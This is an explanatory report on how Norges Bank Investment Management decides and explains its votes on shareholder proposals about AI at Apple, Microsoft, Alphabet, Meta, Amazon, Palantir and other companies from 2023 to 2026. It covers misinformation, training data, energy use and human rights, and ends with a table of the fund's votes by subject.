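# Norges Bank Investment Management's votes on AI-related shareholder proposals

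## How the fund decides and announces its votes

Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), part of Norway's central bank, manages the Government Pension Fund Global, the sovereign wealth fund in which the Norwegian state saves its oil and gas income. The fund owns small stakes in thousands of listed companies, including the largest US technology companies, and votes at more than 10,000 shareholder meetings a year. Since 2023, other shareholders have asked Apple, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and others at some of those meetings for reports on artificial intelligence (AI). The requests concern AI-generated misinformation, the data companies use to train their systems, human rights, and board oversight of AI. NBIM publishes its vote on each request about five days before the meeting, sometimes with a reason.

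Norway's Ministry of Finance is formally responsible for the fund and sets its mandate, while NBIM invests the money, according to NBIM's *Responsible investment 2023*. The objective is the highest possible return at an acceptable level of risk, and responsible investment must be consistent with that objective. So when NBIM supports a request for an AI report, it officially does so as an investor with money at stake. The mandate also ties NBIM to international standards of responsible investment, which is one reason it considers human rights in its assessments.

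In its coverage of NBIM's report for 2025, the pensions trade magazine IPE reported that the fund was worth 20.8 trillion kroner (€1.9 trillion). The fund is invested in 7,201 companies, according to NBIM's 2026 web page *Voting is one of our most important means of influence*. In August 2024, when the number was closer to 9,000, the fund owned 1.5 percent of all listed shares, according to a Reuters interview carried by the Cyprus Mail.

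NBIM owns small stakes in many companies and does not try to run them, so by default it votes as the board recommends. In 2025 it voted on 108,325 proposals and sided with the board on 94 percent of them, according to its responsible investment report. About 2,300 of those proposals came from shareholders, and the rest were management items such as the election of directors. NBIM votes against the board's recommendation when it thinks that the board cannot work effectively or that shareholders' rights lack protection. Its portfolio managers, who know the companies best, took part in voting decisions at 613 companies in 2025, which made up 64 percent of the value of the share portfolio. NBIM does not coordinate its votes with other investors.

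### Shareholder proposals in the United States

A shareholder proposal is a request that one or more shareholders put to a shareholder vote at the annual meeting. Few shareholders attend in person, and most vote by proxy, on a form that the company sends out with its proxy materials. Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, requires a company to include a qualifying proposal in those materials, at little or no cost to the person who filed it (Congressional Research Service, *The Shareholder Proposal Rule*, 2026).

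According to NBIM's *Our voting* (2025), a shareholder can file a proposal at a US company after holding $2,000 of shares for three years, $15,000 for two years, or $25,000 for one. In India, a filer needs 10 percent of the voting rights. NBIM believes that low thresholds and a wide choice of permissible topics largely explain why the United States and Canada produce most of the world's shareholder proposals. Since 2020, US companies have accounted for 65 percent of the environmental and social proposals in the fund's portfolio.

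About 98 percent of US shareholder proposals in a typical season are advisory, according to some estimates that the Congressional Research Service cites, and a board may lawfully ignore one even after a majority has voted for it. State company law gives the board, not the shareholders, authority to manage the business, and the SEC long ago concluded that a proposal ordering a company to act would generally conflict with that law. Filers therefore word their proposals as requests or recommendations.

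In the version of its *Global voting guidelines* online in July 2026, NBIM says it will not support the re-election of the responsible directors if a company has failed to act on a material shareholder request that won a majority the year before. NBIM also thinks that support well short of a majority can influence a board.

Under SEC Rule 14a-8, companies can leave a shareholder proposal off the ballot on any of 13 substantive grounds, for instance that it deals with ordinary business operations. For decades they first asked SEC staff for a letter saying that the staff would not object. The staff stopped answering such requests on 14 August 2026 (Keel, May and Pustulka, 2026, *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*). A month later the commission proposed abolishing the rule, arguing that it exceeds the commission's legal authority (SEC, 2026, fact sheet for *Rescission of Rule 14a-8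 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)*). State law and each company's governing documents would then determine whether a proposal reaches the ballot. McRitchie (2026), who opposes the change, notes in *Lobby Day* that comments closed on 20 November and that a final vote could come before the 2027 season of annual meetings. The rule was in force for all the AI votes from 2023 to 2026.

### The three-stage test

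NBIM treats AI proposals as sustainability proposals, a category that covers most environmental and social topics. NBIM's *Shareholder proposals on sustainability* (2020) describes its three-question method for assessing these proposals, and the flow chart in NBIM's *Our voting* (2024) lists the same questions in the same order.

NBIM first assesses whether a proposal's topic is material to the company. It starts with whether the issue is likely to affect financial performance, though an investor may also consider the company's wider effects on society and the environment. If the topic is not material, NBIM votes against the proposal without assessing it further. In 2020, it gave the example of a proposal that a financial company set targets for using less water. NBIM partly supported this approach with research in which proposals on material topics correlated with later rises in a company's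 value, and proposals on immaterial topics with falls, but it cautioned that such research was at an early stage.

NBIM then considers whether the remaining proposals are too prescriptive. It votes against any that place unreasonable expectations on the company or appear to impose a strategy. NBIM's example is a demand that a company immediately suspend its memberships of trade associations. Shareholders differ in their interests and knowledge, they meet once a year, and an investor with thousands of holdings cannot study every business decision, so it makes sense to leave strategy to a board that they elect. US proposals probably pass this test more easily because they are advisory. In Japan and Australia, shareholders can only file binding proposals, usually as changes to the company's governing documents, and NBIM may find a reasonable request too prescriptive for those documents.

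Finally, NBIM considers whether the proposal addresses an area where the company's disclosure, performance or management appears inadequate. It votes against the proposal if it finds no such gap. Otherwise it votes in favour, although it may side with management and follow up in private where the company has already committed to improve. To judge whether there is a gap, NBIM looks at what the company already publishes and does, compares it with peers and with NBIM's own published expectations, and draws on any talks it has had with the company. It may also consider the filer's motives.

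One path through the chart leads to a vote in favour, and three lead to a vote against. A vote against may mean that NBIM thought the topic was unimportant to the company, the request was too prescriptive, or the company was already doing enough. These reasons are very different, so it is hard to infer NBIM's views on AI from a vote against alone. In its report for 2025, NBIM said it rejected proposals mainly because they were too prescriptive or the company already met its expectations.

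Suppose that shareholders of a large insurer ask its board for a yearly report on how the company oversees the AI system that sorts customers' claims. Claims are the core of an insurer's business, and wrongful refusals can bring lawsuits and fines, so the topic is very likely material. At a gravel producer that uses AI only to schedule its lorries, a similar request would probably fail on materiality alone. The insurer's proposal leaves the contents of the report to the board, so it probably isn't too prescriptive either. If the shareholders instead demanded that the company switch the system off within 90 days, NBIM would most likely vote against the proposal without examining the insurer's record.

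The vote then depends on that record. If the insurer has published one sentence about using AI responsibly, while its competitors describe their controls and name the board committee in charge, NBIM votes for the proposal. If the insurer already reports those things, NBIM votes against the same proposal. If the insurer has told NBIM that a fuller report is on its way, NBIM could vote either way. This last case is the hardest to predict, because outsiders can read the proposal and the company's reports but cannot see the private talks or know how NBIM weighed them.

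### What NBIM publishes before a meeting

Since 2021, NBIM has published its voting intentions five days before each meeting where possible. It says it aims to be predictable, so that companies can anticipate its votes and trace them to its guidelines. For each ballot item, NBIM lists the board's recommendation next to its own vote. When it votes against the board, it adds a rationale, which in its basic form is a passage from the guidelines.

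NBIM's page for Microsoft's 2023 annual meeting gives little explanation of the fund's votes. The board opposed all nine shareholder proposals on the ballot. NBIM supported three, on tax transparency, operations in countries with human rights concerns, and AI-generated misinformation, and gave the same paragraph, its disclosure rationale, word for word under each. In it, NBIM says it will consider supporting a well-founded proposal where a company's disclosure "does not meet our needs as a financial investor", and rules out proposals that impose a strategy or prescribe detailed methods. NBIM thus indicated that it found Microsoft's reporting on AI misinformation inadequate, but did not specify what was missing.

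NBIM voted with the board on the other six proposals and gave no reason, so the page doesn't show at which stage each one failed.

In 2024, NBIM began publishing expanded rationales for selected votes, and it has also explained some of its votes in support of boards. For example, it opposed a climate resolution at the oil company Shell because it believed Shell's transition plan was in line with the Paris Agreement, according to *Largest sovereign wealth fund, Norges Bank, will vote against Paris-alignment at Shell* by Follow This, the resolution's sponsor. The Norwegian campaign group Framtiden i våre hender classified the rationales NBIM gave for its votes on 21 climate resolutions in the first half of 2024.

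When NBIM opposes a proposal because it thinks the company is already doing enough, its standard explanation is the no-gap rationale. This is based on a guideline under which NBIM opposes requests to companies that show no "significant gaps in their management or reporting" of the risk in question. The stated reason is therefore the company's record, not the proposal's topic or wording, but the boilerplate text does not identify the policies or reports that satisfied NBIM. NBIM has not promised to explain every such vote, since its 2026 web page commits it to giving an explanation only when it votes against the board.

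The meeting pages are good evidence of how NBIM intended to vote, but they have other limits. In the disclaimer, NBIM reserves the right to change its mind without notice. The pages also don't show how many shares it voted. The fund earned about 5.8 billion kroner from lending shares in 2025, and it cannot vote on shares while they are on loan. NBIM always keeps back part of each holding so that it can vote at every meeting, and it may restrict lending before an important vote, but it warns that the votes it casts may differ significantly from its published holding.

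### The 2023 view on responsible AI

Neither the three-stage test nor the guidelines mention AI. NBIM set out its views on AI in a separate statement in August 2023, written by its chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, and its chief governance and compliance officer, Carine Smith Ihenacho, with the corporate governance team. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho expected AI to bring great opportunities and "severe and uncharted risks", including large-scale misinformation and harm to privacy. They favoured comprehensive regulation, partly because it would make markets more predictable, and said that companies that develop or own AI systems have a particular responsibility.

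The fund holds boards accountable for the responsible development and use of AI. It expects boards to have AI expertise in proportion to the company's exposure to the technology, and to oversee AI policies that match international standards such as the OECD's AI principles.

Companies should be able to explain how they designed, trained and tested their AI systems, and people should know when they are dealing with AI or looking at synthetic content.

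Tangen and Smith Ihenacho want risk management to cover a system's limits and the consequences if it fails, with extra controls where the possible harm is severe. They also want independent verification and regular audits.

Much of this resembles what shareholders have since asked technology companies to report, but it requires less disclosure to shareholders. A company can be able to explain how a model was trained without publishing the explanation. The two also ask companies to inform "relevant and trusted third parties, such as auditors or regulators", which a company could do without telling shareholders anything. The view doesn't commit NBIM to voting for any kind of proposal, either. NBIM's published views can influence its votes, however. After it issued one on corporate lobbying in August 2024, it supported more than 80 percent of proposals on that topic in the first half of 2025,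 citing the view. Whether the AI view has had a similar effect has to be judged from the voting record.

NBIM has also shared the view privately with the boards of 60 of its largest holdings, according to its 2023 report as cited by Reuters. In the August 2024 interview, Smith Ihenacho said that "a lot of competence building needs to be done at board level". She wanted directors as a group to know whether the company's uses of AI were high or low risk, where customers met the technology, and what the company's policy was, but she did not want every board to recruit an AI specialist. She said NBIM spent more time on governance structure with large technology companies, asking whether the board was involved and whether there was a proper policy. She named no companies. The number of these talks is hard to estimate because NBIM's table of company meetings for 2025 has rows for data privacy and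 children's rights but none for AI.

The August 2023 view was still on NBIM's website in July 2026, but it is unclear whether NBIM has revised it since. NBIM has changed its voting guidelines, but not on this subject. The sustainability section has a shorter heading than the paragraph NBIM printed on the Microsoft page in 2023, and a new sentence encourages companies to use the IFRS sustainability standards, a global set of reporting rules. The sentence about disclosure that falls short of an investor's needs has not changed.

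## Votes on AI transparency, misinformation, training data and energy

On 28 February 2024, Apple's shareholders voted on whether the company should publish a "transparency report" on its use of AI in its business operations and any ethical guidelines it had adopted for the technology. The pension trust of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US labour unions, had filed the proposal. Under its terms, Apple could leave out anything proprietary and keep the cost reasonable.

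*Report on the use of AI at APPLE INC*, an entry in the resolution database of the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), reproduces the AFL-CIO's arguments. The union worried that AI could discriminate against employees, replace them, violate customers' privacy and produce fake media during elections. It cited the 2023 Hollywood strikes as an example of the labour disputes that ethical guidelines might prevent. It also argued that nobody should train AI on copyrighted works, or on performers' voices and likenesses, without transparency, consent and compensation.

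Before the meeting, the SEC ruled that companies like Apple could not keep such requests off the ballot (Goldman, 2024, *Generative AI is in the crosshairs at Meta and Alphabet annual meetings*). Apple then urged shareholders to vote against the request, calling the report's scope "overly broad" and saying that publishing the report could reveal strategic plans and harm its competitive position, according to MacRumors' *Major Shareholders Planning to Force Apple to Reveal Use of AI*. Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, recommended supporting the request because Apple's guidelines did not identify the risks of using AI.

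NBIM and the British asset manager Legal & General, then Apple's eighth- and tenth-largest shareholders, announced before the meeting that they would vote in favour. Legal & General had met Apple to discuss AI, but Apple had declined to be more open. NBIM wrote that the board should account for the "social consequences of its operations and products", MacRumors reported. The phrase comes from the disclosure rationale, so NBIM found Apple's reporting inadequate and evidently did not consider the request too prescriptive. The proposal received 37.5 percent of the vote, according to ESG Investor's *Apple AI Proposal Galvanises Investors*.

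Shareholders of two media companies, Netflix and Warner Bros. Discovery, voted in June 2024 on nearly the same request, with an added question about the board's role in overseeing AI. *Investor Views on AI Oversight* (Stewart and Meng, 2025), a Morningstar study of how 35 asset managers voted on 15 AI proposals, reports that NBIM supported both. Total support was 43 percent at Netflix and 24 percent at Warner. The asset manager Schroders, which had supported the Apple request, opposed these two because it feared the companies would have to disclose commercially sensitive information. Disney was due to hold a similar vote in April 2024, but no record of NBIM's vote there was found.

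NBIM did not support every general request about AI, though. Also in June 2024, it voted against a shareholder proposal asking the restaurant chain Chipotle to report on its principles for addressing the effects of AI and automation on its workforce. NBIM gave the no-gap rationale. The proposal received 19 percent of the vote.

### Misinformation

The activist investment firm Arjuna Capital led a series of proposals on AI-generated misinformation, beginning at Microsoft in December 2023. Krist Novoselic, the former Nirvana bassist and a long-time Microsoft shareholder, presented the first one and accused the company of releasing AI technology without proper guardrails. Arjuna asked for a yearly report on the risks of such misinformation to the company's business and the public, what the company plans to do about the harm, and how well its efforts work. NBIM voted in favour, and the proposal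 received 21 percent of the vote.

In 2024 Arjuna made almost the same request to Meta and Alphabet. PRI's *Report on Generative AI Misinformation/Disinformation Risks* shows that its case at Alphabet was partly financial. US law has historically protected internet companies from liability for content that other people post, but legal experts cited by Arjuna thought this protection unlikely to cover content that Alphabet's own systems generate. If they are right, Alphabet could face lawsuits over a chatbot's false statements that it would not face over false statements in its search results. Arjuna also cited that year's elections in the United States, India, Mexico and Russia.

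Both boards replied that they were already doing enough. Meta pointed to its "five pillars of Responsible AI" and its spending on safety, and called the report unnecessary. Alphabet cited its risk frameworks, pre-launch testing and continuing fine-tuning of its models, and public reporting, according to Goldman. Stewart and Meng found that BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, accepted this argument at both companies, but NBIM did not and voted for both proposals. Total support was 17 percent at Meta and just under 18 percent at Alphabet, where the founders hold much of the voting power.

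Microsoft shareholders voted on the proposal again in December 2024. Since the first vote, Microsoft had published a Responsible AI Transparency Report describing how it measures and manages AI risks. The asset manager Aberdeen cited this report when it voted against. NBIM again voted in favour, giving the same rationale about disclosure as a year earlier, so the new report apparently did not meet its needs, though NBIM did not say why. The insurer and asset manager Aviva, which also voted in favour, said Microsoft's reporting had gaps, particularly on whether its countermeasures worked.

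Misinformation then largely disappeared from these ballots for a year. Glass Lewis' *Proxy Paper Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025) lists no proposal on it for Meta's 2025 ballot. The closest item requested a report on software that identifies deepfakes. No record of the fund's 2025 votes at Meta or Alphabet was found. At Microsoft in December 2025, shareholders voted instead on a request for a report about the risks of censorship in generative AI, which is nearly the opposite concern. NBIM voted against it, giving the no-gap rationale.

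In June 2026 Alphabet's shareholders voted on a more demanding request, for a third party to assess how the company mitigates AI-generated misinformation. NBIM supported it and again gave the disclosure rationale. NBIM therefore did not consider an outside assessment too prescriptive, which is consistent with the call for independent verification in its 2023 view on AI. It has supported all five misinformation proposals on which its vote is known.

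### Three AI proposals at Microsoft in 2024

Microsoft's December 2024 ballot is the most useful for understanding NBIM's approach, because it included three AI proposals and NBIM gave a different reason for each vote. NBIM voted for a report on misinformation and against reports on AI training data and on AI for the oil and gas industry.

The oil and gas proposal failed at the first stage of NBIM's test. Its backers wanted Microsoft to report on the risks it faced from supplying AI and other advanced technology for new oil and gas production. NBIM replied that the proposal did not address "a material sustainability risk or salient issue for the sector". This was an unusual answer. Stewart and Meng found no investor rationale that dismissed any of the 15 proposals they studied as immaterial, but they seem to have missed NBIM's. The proposal received 10 percent of the vote.

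The other two proposals are harder to tell apart. The training-data proposal asked for a report on the risks from "real or potential unethical or improper usage of external data" in developing AI, the steps Microsoft takes to reduce those risks, and how it measures their effectiveness. The misinformation proposal made nearly the same request about a different subject. Both gave Microsoft a year to publish, called for yearly updates, limited the cost and let the company omit proprietary information, so if one was too prescriptive, the other almost certainly was too.

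NBIM distinguished between the two proposals based on Microsoft's record on each issue. Its rationales suggest that it thought Microsoft reported too little on misinformation but managed and reported on training data without significant gaps.

Other investors disagreed about that record. Aviva and Schroders voted as NBIM did, for the misinformation report and against the one on data. Aberdeen and Legal & General voted the opposite way on both. Legal & General considered Microsoft a leader in its disclosures on the risks of generative AI. On data, Aberdeen found little more than a pledge to prevent copyright infringement, without a detailed strategy, and thought the request was not overly burdensome given what Microsoft already reported. Microsoft's shareholders as a whole also gave more support to the data proposal (36 percent) than to the misinformation proposal (19 percent). This does not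 prove NBIM wrong, but it does show that the adequacy of Microsoft's reporting on training data was not obvious.

### Training data

NBIM has opposed training data proposals at every meeting where its vote is known. After the Microsoft vote, it opposed proposals at Apple in February 2025, Amazon in May 2025, Microsoft again in December 2025, Meta in May 2026 and Alphabet in June 2026. It gave the no-gap rationale all six times. Meta's shareholders also voted on the issue in 2025, when support was 9.9 percent according to PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. The fund's vote at that meeting was not found.

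The filers mainly worried that AI developers would run short of good public data and turn to personal information, copyrighted works or their customers' business secrets. PRI's *Report on AI Data Sourcing Accountability* says that at Microsoft, the filers cited the *New York Times* copyright lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI, and allegations that OpenAI had scraped private information from the web. They also mentioned Recall, a Windows feature that records what appears on a user's screen and makes it searchable.

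In 2025 the filers returned and addressed disclosure more directly, writing that Microsoft had said little about which user data it or its partners might keep for training, and that it published no metrics for judging its work on data ethics (PRI's *Report on AI Data Usage Oversight at Microsoft Corporation*). NBIM's test is meant to detect this kind of gap. NBIM voted against the proposal with the same standard text, which addresses neither point.

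These votes don't contradict NBIM's 2023 view that companies should be able to explain how they trained their AI systems, since that view does not ask companies to publish the explanation. In its no-gap rationale, NBIM also says it may consider "direction of travel and pace of change". A vote against a proposal could therefore mean that the company's reporting was already good, or only that it was improving fast enough.

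The wording of the proposals may also have mattered. At Apple, the filers asked about risks from "Apple's unethical or improper usage of external data", which presumes wrongdoing, and an investor could reasonably refuse to endorse that. But NBIM also opposed the Microsoft proposal, which covered "real or potential" misuse. NBIM's disclosure rationale includes the condition that proposals be well-founded, but NBIM did not say that these proposals failed to meet it.

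NBIM's votes at Apple are perhaps the hardest to explain. In February 2024 it found the company's disclosure on AI inadequate and supported a proposal whose backers complained, among other things, about training on copyrighted work. A year later it opposed a proposal on training data because it found no significant gap in Apple's disclosure. Apple may have published more by then, or NBIM may never have considered training data the weak part of Apple's reporting. Aviva supported the 2025 proposal, citing a lawsuit over eavesdropping by Apple's assistant Siri and the company's partnership with OpenAI, which faced several copyright cases. The proposal received 12 percent of the vote, about a third of the support for the one at Microsoft.

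NBIM gives company-specific reasons for its votes, but the subject of a proposal has so far predicted its vote better than the company has. *Our voting* (2025) says that consistency does not mean voting the same way every year or at every company, yet NBIM has voted the same way each time on misinformation and training data. It could have examined five companies' reporting on training data and found all five adequate, which is plausible because large technology companies tend to publish similar policies. It could also have a settled view that a separate report on training data adds little. The standard text fits both explanations, and six votes are too few to decide between them. NBIM supported a request concerning data protection in AI chatbots on Meta's 2026 ballot, so it does not regard every question about AI and data as settled.

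### Energy, water and oil

Training and running AI requires large data centres, which use a lot of electricity and often water for cooling. Shareholders have asked several companies how the growth of AI fits with their climate promises. NBIM opposed such requests at Amazon in 2025 and 2026, and at Meta and Alphabet in 2026. At Alphabet it also opposed a request for a report on whether the company's water policies match its AI development. NBIM gave the no-gap rationale for all of these votes.

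On the same Amazon ballot in 2025, however, NBIM supported a proposal that Amazon disclose all its material Scope 3 emissions, which arise in a company's supply chain and from the use of its products. NBIM thus found a gap in Amazon's overall emissions reporting, but not in its reporting on data centres. The data-centre proposal received more than 10 percent of the vote that year, according to *Resolution Rejections* (Grogan-Fenn, 2026). It failed again in 2026, according to Barchart's *Amazon.com shareholders back board as Jassy touts AI, AWS growth*, which gave no percentages. Meta's version received 6.9 percent, according to *Meta AGM Results*, a newsletter post from 2026.

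NBIM opposed the oil and gas report at Microsoft in both 2024 and 2025 but gave different reasons. In 2024 it said that the issue was not material. When the proposal came back in December 2025, NBIM used the no-gap rationale, which, read literally, means that it had come to see the issue as material but was content with how Microsoft handled it. Microsoft does have a relevant policy, as Aberdeen noted in 2024. The policy requires energy companies that buy customised services to have a target for their operational emissions. But NBIM did not comment on the change, and may simply have attached a different standard paragraph.

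### The votes by subject

The voting records for Apple, Netflix, Warner Bros. Discovery and Chipotle, and for Meta and Alphabet in 2024, come from Stewart and Meng. The rest come from NBIM's meeting pages.

| Meeting | Request | Fund's vote | Rationale | Total support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI use** | | | | |
| Apple, Feb 2024 | AI use and ethical guidelines | For | Disclosure | 37.5% |
| Warner Bros. Discovery, June 2024 | AI use and oversight | For | Not found | 24% |
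| Netflix, June 2024 | AI use and oversight | For | Not found | 43% |
| Chipotle, June 2024 | Effects of AI and automation on workers | Against | No-gap | 19% |
| **Misinformation and speech** | | | | |
| Microsoft, Dec 2023 | AI misinformation | For | Disclosure | 21% |
| Meta, May 2024 | AI misinformation | For | Not found | 17% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | AI misinformation | For | Not found | 17.6% |
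| Microsoft, Dec 2024 | AI misinformation | For | Disclosure | 19% |
| Meta, May 2025 | Deepfake-identifying software | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Microsoft, Dec 2025 | Censorship in generative AI | Against | No-gap | Not found |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Third-party assessment on AI misinformation | For | Disclosure | Not found |
| **Training data** | | | | |
| Microsoft, Dec 2024 | External data | Against | No-gap | 36.2% |
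| Apple, Feb 2025 | External data | Against | No-gap | 12% |
| Amazon, May 2025 | External data | Against | No-gap | Not found |
| Meta, May 2025 | External data | Not found | Not found | 9.9% |
| Microsoft, Dec 2025 | External data | Against | No-gap | Not found |
| Meta, May 2026 | External data | Against | No-gap | 10.2% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | External data | Against | No-gap | Not found |
| **Energy, water and oil** | | | | |
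| Microsoft, Dec 2024 | AI for oil and gas | Against | Not material | 10% |
| Amazon, May 2025 | Data centres and climate commitments | Against | No-gap | Over 10% |
| Microsoft, Dec 2025 | AI for oil and gas | Against | No-gap | Not found |
| Amazon, May 2026 | Data centres and climate commitments | Against | No-gap | Not found |
| Meta, May 2026 | Data centres and climate commitments | Against | No-gap | 6.9% |
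| Alphabet, June 2026 | Climate goals and AI energy demand | Against | No-gap | Not found |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Water use and AI development | Against | No-gap | Not found |

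## Votes on human rights, privacy and board oversight of AI

Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet sell AI and cloud computing to governments as well as businesses. Shareholders have repeatedly asked these companies how they check whether customers are using the services to spy on or repress people, and what they do if so. NBIM's votes on these requests are harder to predict than its votes on misinformation and training data, because it has supported a request at one company and opposed a very similar one at another.

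At Amazon's meeting in May 2023, some shareholders proposed an independent study of the risks of Rekognition, the company's facial recognition service. Others proposed a report on customer due diligence, meaning a company's checks on its customers and how they use its products. NBIM supported the Rekognition study, citing the disclosure rationale, and opposed the due diligence report without giving a reason. At the time, it usually gave no reason when it voted with a board.

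The two requests overlap, since a study of Rekognition would have to look at who buys it and why. But the Rekognition request covered one product with obvious human rights risks, while a report on all of Amazon's customers would have been much larger. NBIM may have found the larger request too prescriptive or thought Amazon's checks were adequate. Shareholders filed both proposals again for 2024, according to the Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *2024 Big Tech Proposals* (2024). No record of NBIM's votes on them has turned up.

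### Microsoft and high-risk countries

NBIM supported proposals for a report on the risks of Microsoft's operations in countries with significant human rights concerns in 2023, 2024 and 2025, giving the disclosure rationale each time. According to the technology news site GeekWire, the 2025 proposal came from an individual shareholder and concerned data centres in Saudi Arabia and countries with similar records. It called for Microsoft to evaluate the risk that states would use its technology for surveillance or repression, and received 27.5 percent of the vote.

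In both 2023 and 2024, NBIM voted against a proposal asking Microsoft to report on the risks of weapons development. It gave no reason in 2023 and cited the no-gap rationale in 2024.

### The dispute over Microsoft's 2025 meeting

In December 2025 Microsoft's shareholders also voted on a proposal for a report on the company's human rights due diligence. Under the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights, companies should identify and prevent harm to people, and report on how well their efforts work. The filers asked Microsoft to assess how effectively it prevents, identifies and addresses customers' misuse of its AI and cloud services.

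PRI's *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation* reproduces the filing shareholders' case. They complained that Microsoft claims to carry out due diligence but does not explain whether this works or how it covers customers' use of its products. Their main example was the Israeli military's reported use of Microsoft's technology in Gaza. They also wrote that Chinese start-ups from a Microsoft incubator programme later worked with police in Xinjiang, and quoted Microsoft's admission that it lacks "visibility into how customers use our software on their own servers".

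Published accounts of NBIM's vote seem to contradict each other. In *Norway's $2.1 Trillion Fund Backs Microsoft in Human Rights Vote*, Skjeseth (2025) reported that NBIM had voted against the due diligence proposal. On the same day, Fouche and Adomaitis reported for Reuters that the fund would defy Microsoft's management and support a human rights proposal. After the meeting, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that fights antisemitism, and JLens, an affiliated investment adviser, wrote in a press release that the due diligence proposal had "received backing from Norway's Government Pension Fund Global" (ADL, 2025).

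NBIM's page for the meeting shows that it intended to vote for item 8, the report on high-risk countries, and against item 9, the report on due diligence. The two news reports are both correct but concern different items. The ADL's statement is wrong about NBIM's published intention. The ADL probably confused the two items, which is easy to do because NBIM lists item 9 as "Human Rights Risk Assessment", without the words "due diligence". NBIM could have changed its mind after publishing, but the ADL offered no evidence that it did.

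The due diligence proposal received 26.3 percent of the vote, with 1.34 billion votes for and 3.74 billion against, according to a filing by Microsoft (2025). Institutional Shareholder Services had recommended voting for it, which GeekWire called rare for a first-time proposal, while Glass Lewis, its main competitor, had opposed it. The two human rights proposals received far more support than the other four shareholder proposals. The one on training data received just over 13 percent, the one on oil and gas 8.75 percent, and the two on censorship less than 1 percent each.

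NBIM gave the no-gap rationale for its vote against the due diligence report. This is surprising because in September 2025 Microsoft had cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit's access to some of its cloud services, after finding evidence that supported a *Guardian* report about surveillance of Palestinian civilians. NBIM may have given Microsoft credit for investigating and acting. But an earlier Microsoft review had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza, and the company found the misuse only after journalists reported it. That seems more relevant to the proposal, which was about whether Microsoft's checks work.

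The ADL and JLens opposed the proposal for a different reason, considering it a campaign against a single country and aligned with the movement to boycott Israel. Much of the filers' argument concerns Israel, but the request names no country and would cover all of Microsoft's customers. NBIM did not mention this objection in its rationale.

Microsoft's shareholders will vote on due diligence again on 8 December 2026. In *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), the campaign group Investor Advocates for Social Justice says the filers together hold more than $300 million of Microsoft shares, up from $80 million a year earlier. It also argues that Microsoft's June 2026 summary of its second review did not explain the review's methods or establish whether the Israeli military had used the surveillance data to choose targets. As of 5 December, the vote has not taken place and NBIM's voting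 intention has not been found.

### Meta, Palantir and Alphabet in 2026

In 2026, NBIM supported three requests similar to the one it had voted against at Microsoft. In May it voted for a report assessing Meta's human rights due diligence processes, giving disclosure as its reason. On the same ballot it supported a report on antisemitism and hate on Meta's platforms.

Palantir's meeting followed on 3 June. The company makes software that governments and businesses use to analyse large data sets, and its customers include the CIA, the Pentagon, US immigration agencies and Israel's military. NBIM backed all three shareholder proposals, according to the Bloomberg report *$2.3 trillion Norway fund backs human rights review* (ThePrint, 2026). The proposals were for a third-party assessment of Palantir's human rights due diligence, a human rights impact assessment and a report on political contributions.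 On its Norwegian voting page, *Vår stemmegivning*, NBIM gave the disclosure rationale for the two human rights requests.

The proposals had almost no chance of passing because Palantir's founders control the company. A nun whose congregation was among the filers said 56 percent of non-insider investors had voted for the impact assessment, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice.

Bloomberg interpreted the Palantir votes as a sign that the fund was becoming more political under pressure from the Norwegian public. Amnesty and several political parties had criticised its investment in the company, but the votes are weak evidence that NBIM gave in to this pressure, because it had used the same rationale to support the Rekognition study three years earlier. One could also interpret its 2025 Microsoft vote as a sign that it was becoming less political under pressure from the US, since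 some US lawmakers had attacked the fund a few months earlier for selling its shares in Caterpillar over Israel's use of the company's bulldozers. NBIM's published reasons support neither interpretation.

Two days after Palantir's meeting, Alphabet's shareholders voted on a proposal that NBIM lists as a report on customer data privacy risks. The title is rather misleading, because the proposal mainly concerns governments that use Google's cloud and AI services. According to Nolan (2026), in *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*, the filers wanted Alphabet to evaluate how gaps in its governance could let its products assist in "surveillance, censorship, profiling, and targeting", and to recommend ways to reduce the risk. They cited Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government.

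More than 40 investors, led by Zevin Asset Management, backed the proposal. Marcela Pinilla of Zevin wanted to know whether Google can see how governments use the tools they buy from it, and whether it would intervene if it found misuse. Alphabet replied that it already had a "robust, multi-layered framework" for privacy and security and that its disclosures were meaningful. The ADL and JLens again objected that the proposal singled out Israel. NBIM voted in favour, citing the disclosure rationale, so it evidently did not accept Alphabet's reply.

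This is close to what the filers had asked of Microsoft six months earlier. NBIM may have seen a difference in the companies' records. Microsoft had cut off a military customer, whereas Alphabet had dropped a pledge not to pursue weapons and certain kinds of surveillance from its AI principles in 2025. Or NBIM may have become more demanding in 2026. It opposed the due diligence proposals at Amazon in 2023 and Microsoft in 2025, then supported those at Meta and Palantir in 2026, which fits either explanation.

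NBIM sometimes changes its vote on a subject. It opposed a third-party audit of Amazon's working conditions in 2023 but supported an independent audit of the company's warehouse conditions in 2025. If NBIM opposes the Microsoft proposal again in December 2026, that would suggest it considers Microsoft's reporting better than Meta's or Palantir's. A vote in favour would be harder to interpret, since either NBIM's standards or its opinion of Microsoft could have changed.

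### Advertising and chatbots

Some proposals concern how a company's own AI affects its users, rather than how customers use it. Each year from 2023 to 2025, Alphabet's shareholders voted on a proposal to assess Google's targeted advertising, which uses AI to decide who sees which advertisement. *Stockholder Proposal Number 12 Regarding Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2025) requested an independent study of the actual and potential effects on human rights. No record of NBIM's vote has been found for any of the three years. Alphabet's 2026 ballot had no such proposal, and NBIM's support for an impact assessment at Palantir is weak evidence of how it would vote on one for Google's advertising.

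In May 2026, NBIM voted for a proposal that Meta oversee and report on a data protection impact assessment of its generative AI chatbots. Such an assessment examines what personal data a system collects, what happens to the data and how this could harm people. NBIM gave disclosure as its reason for supporting the proposal.

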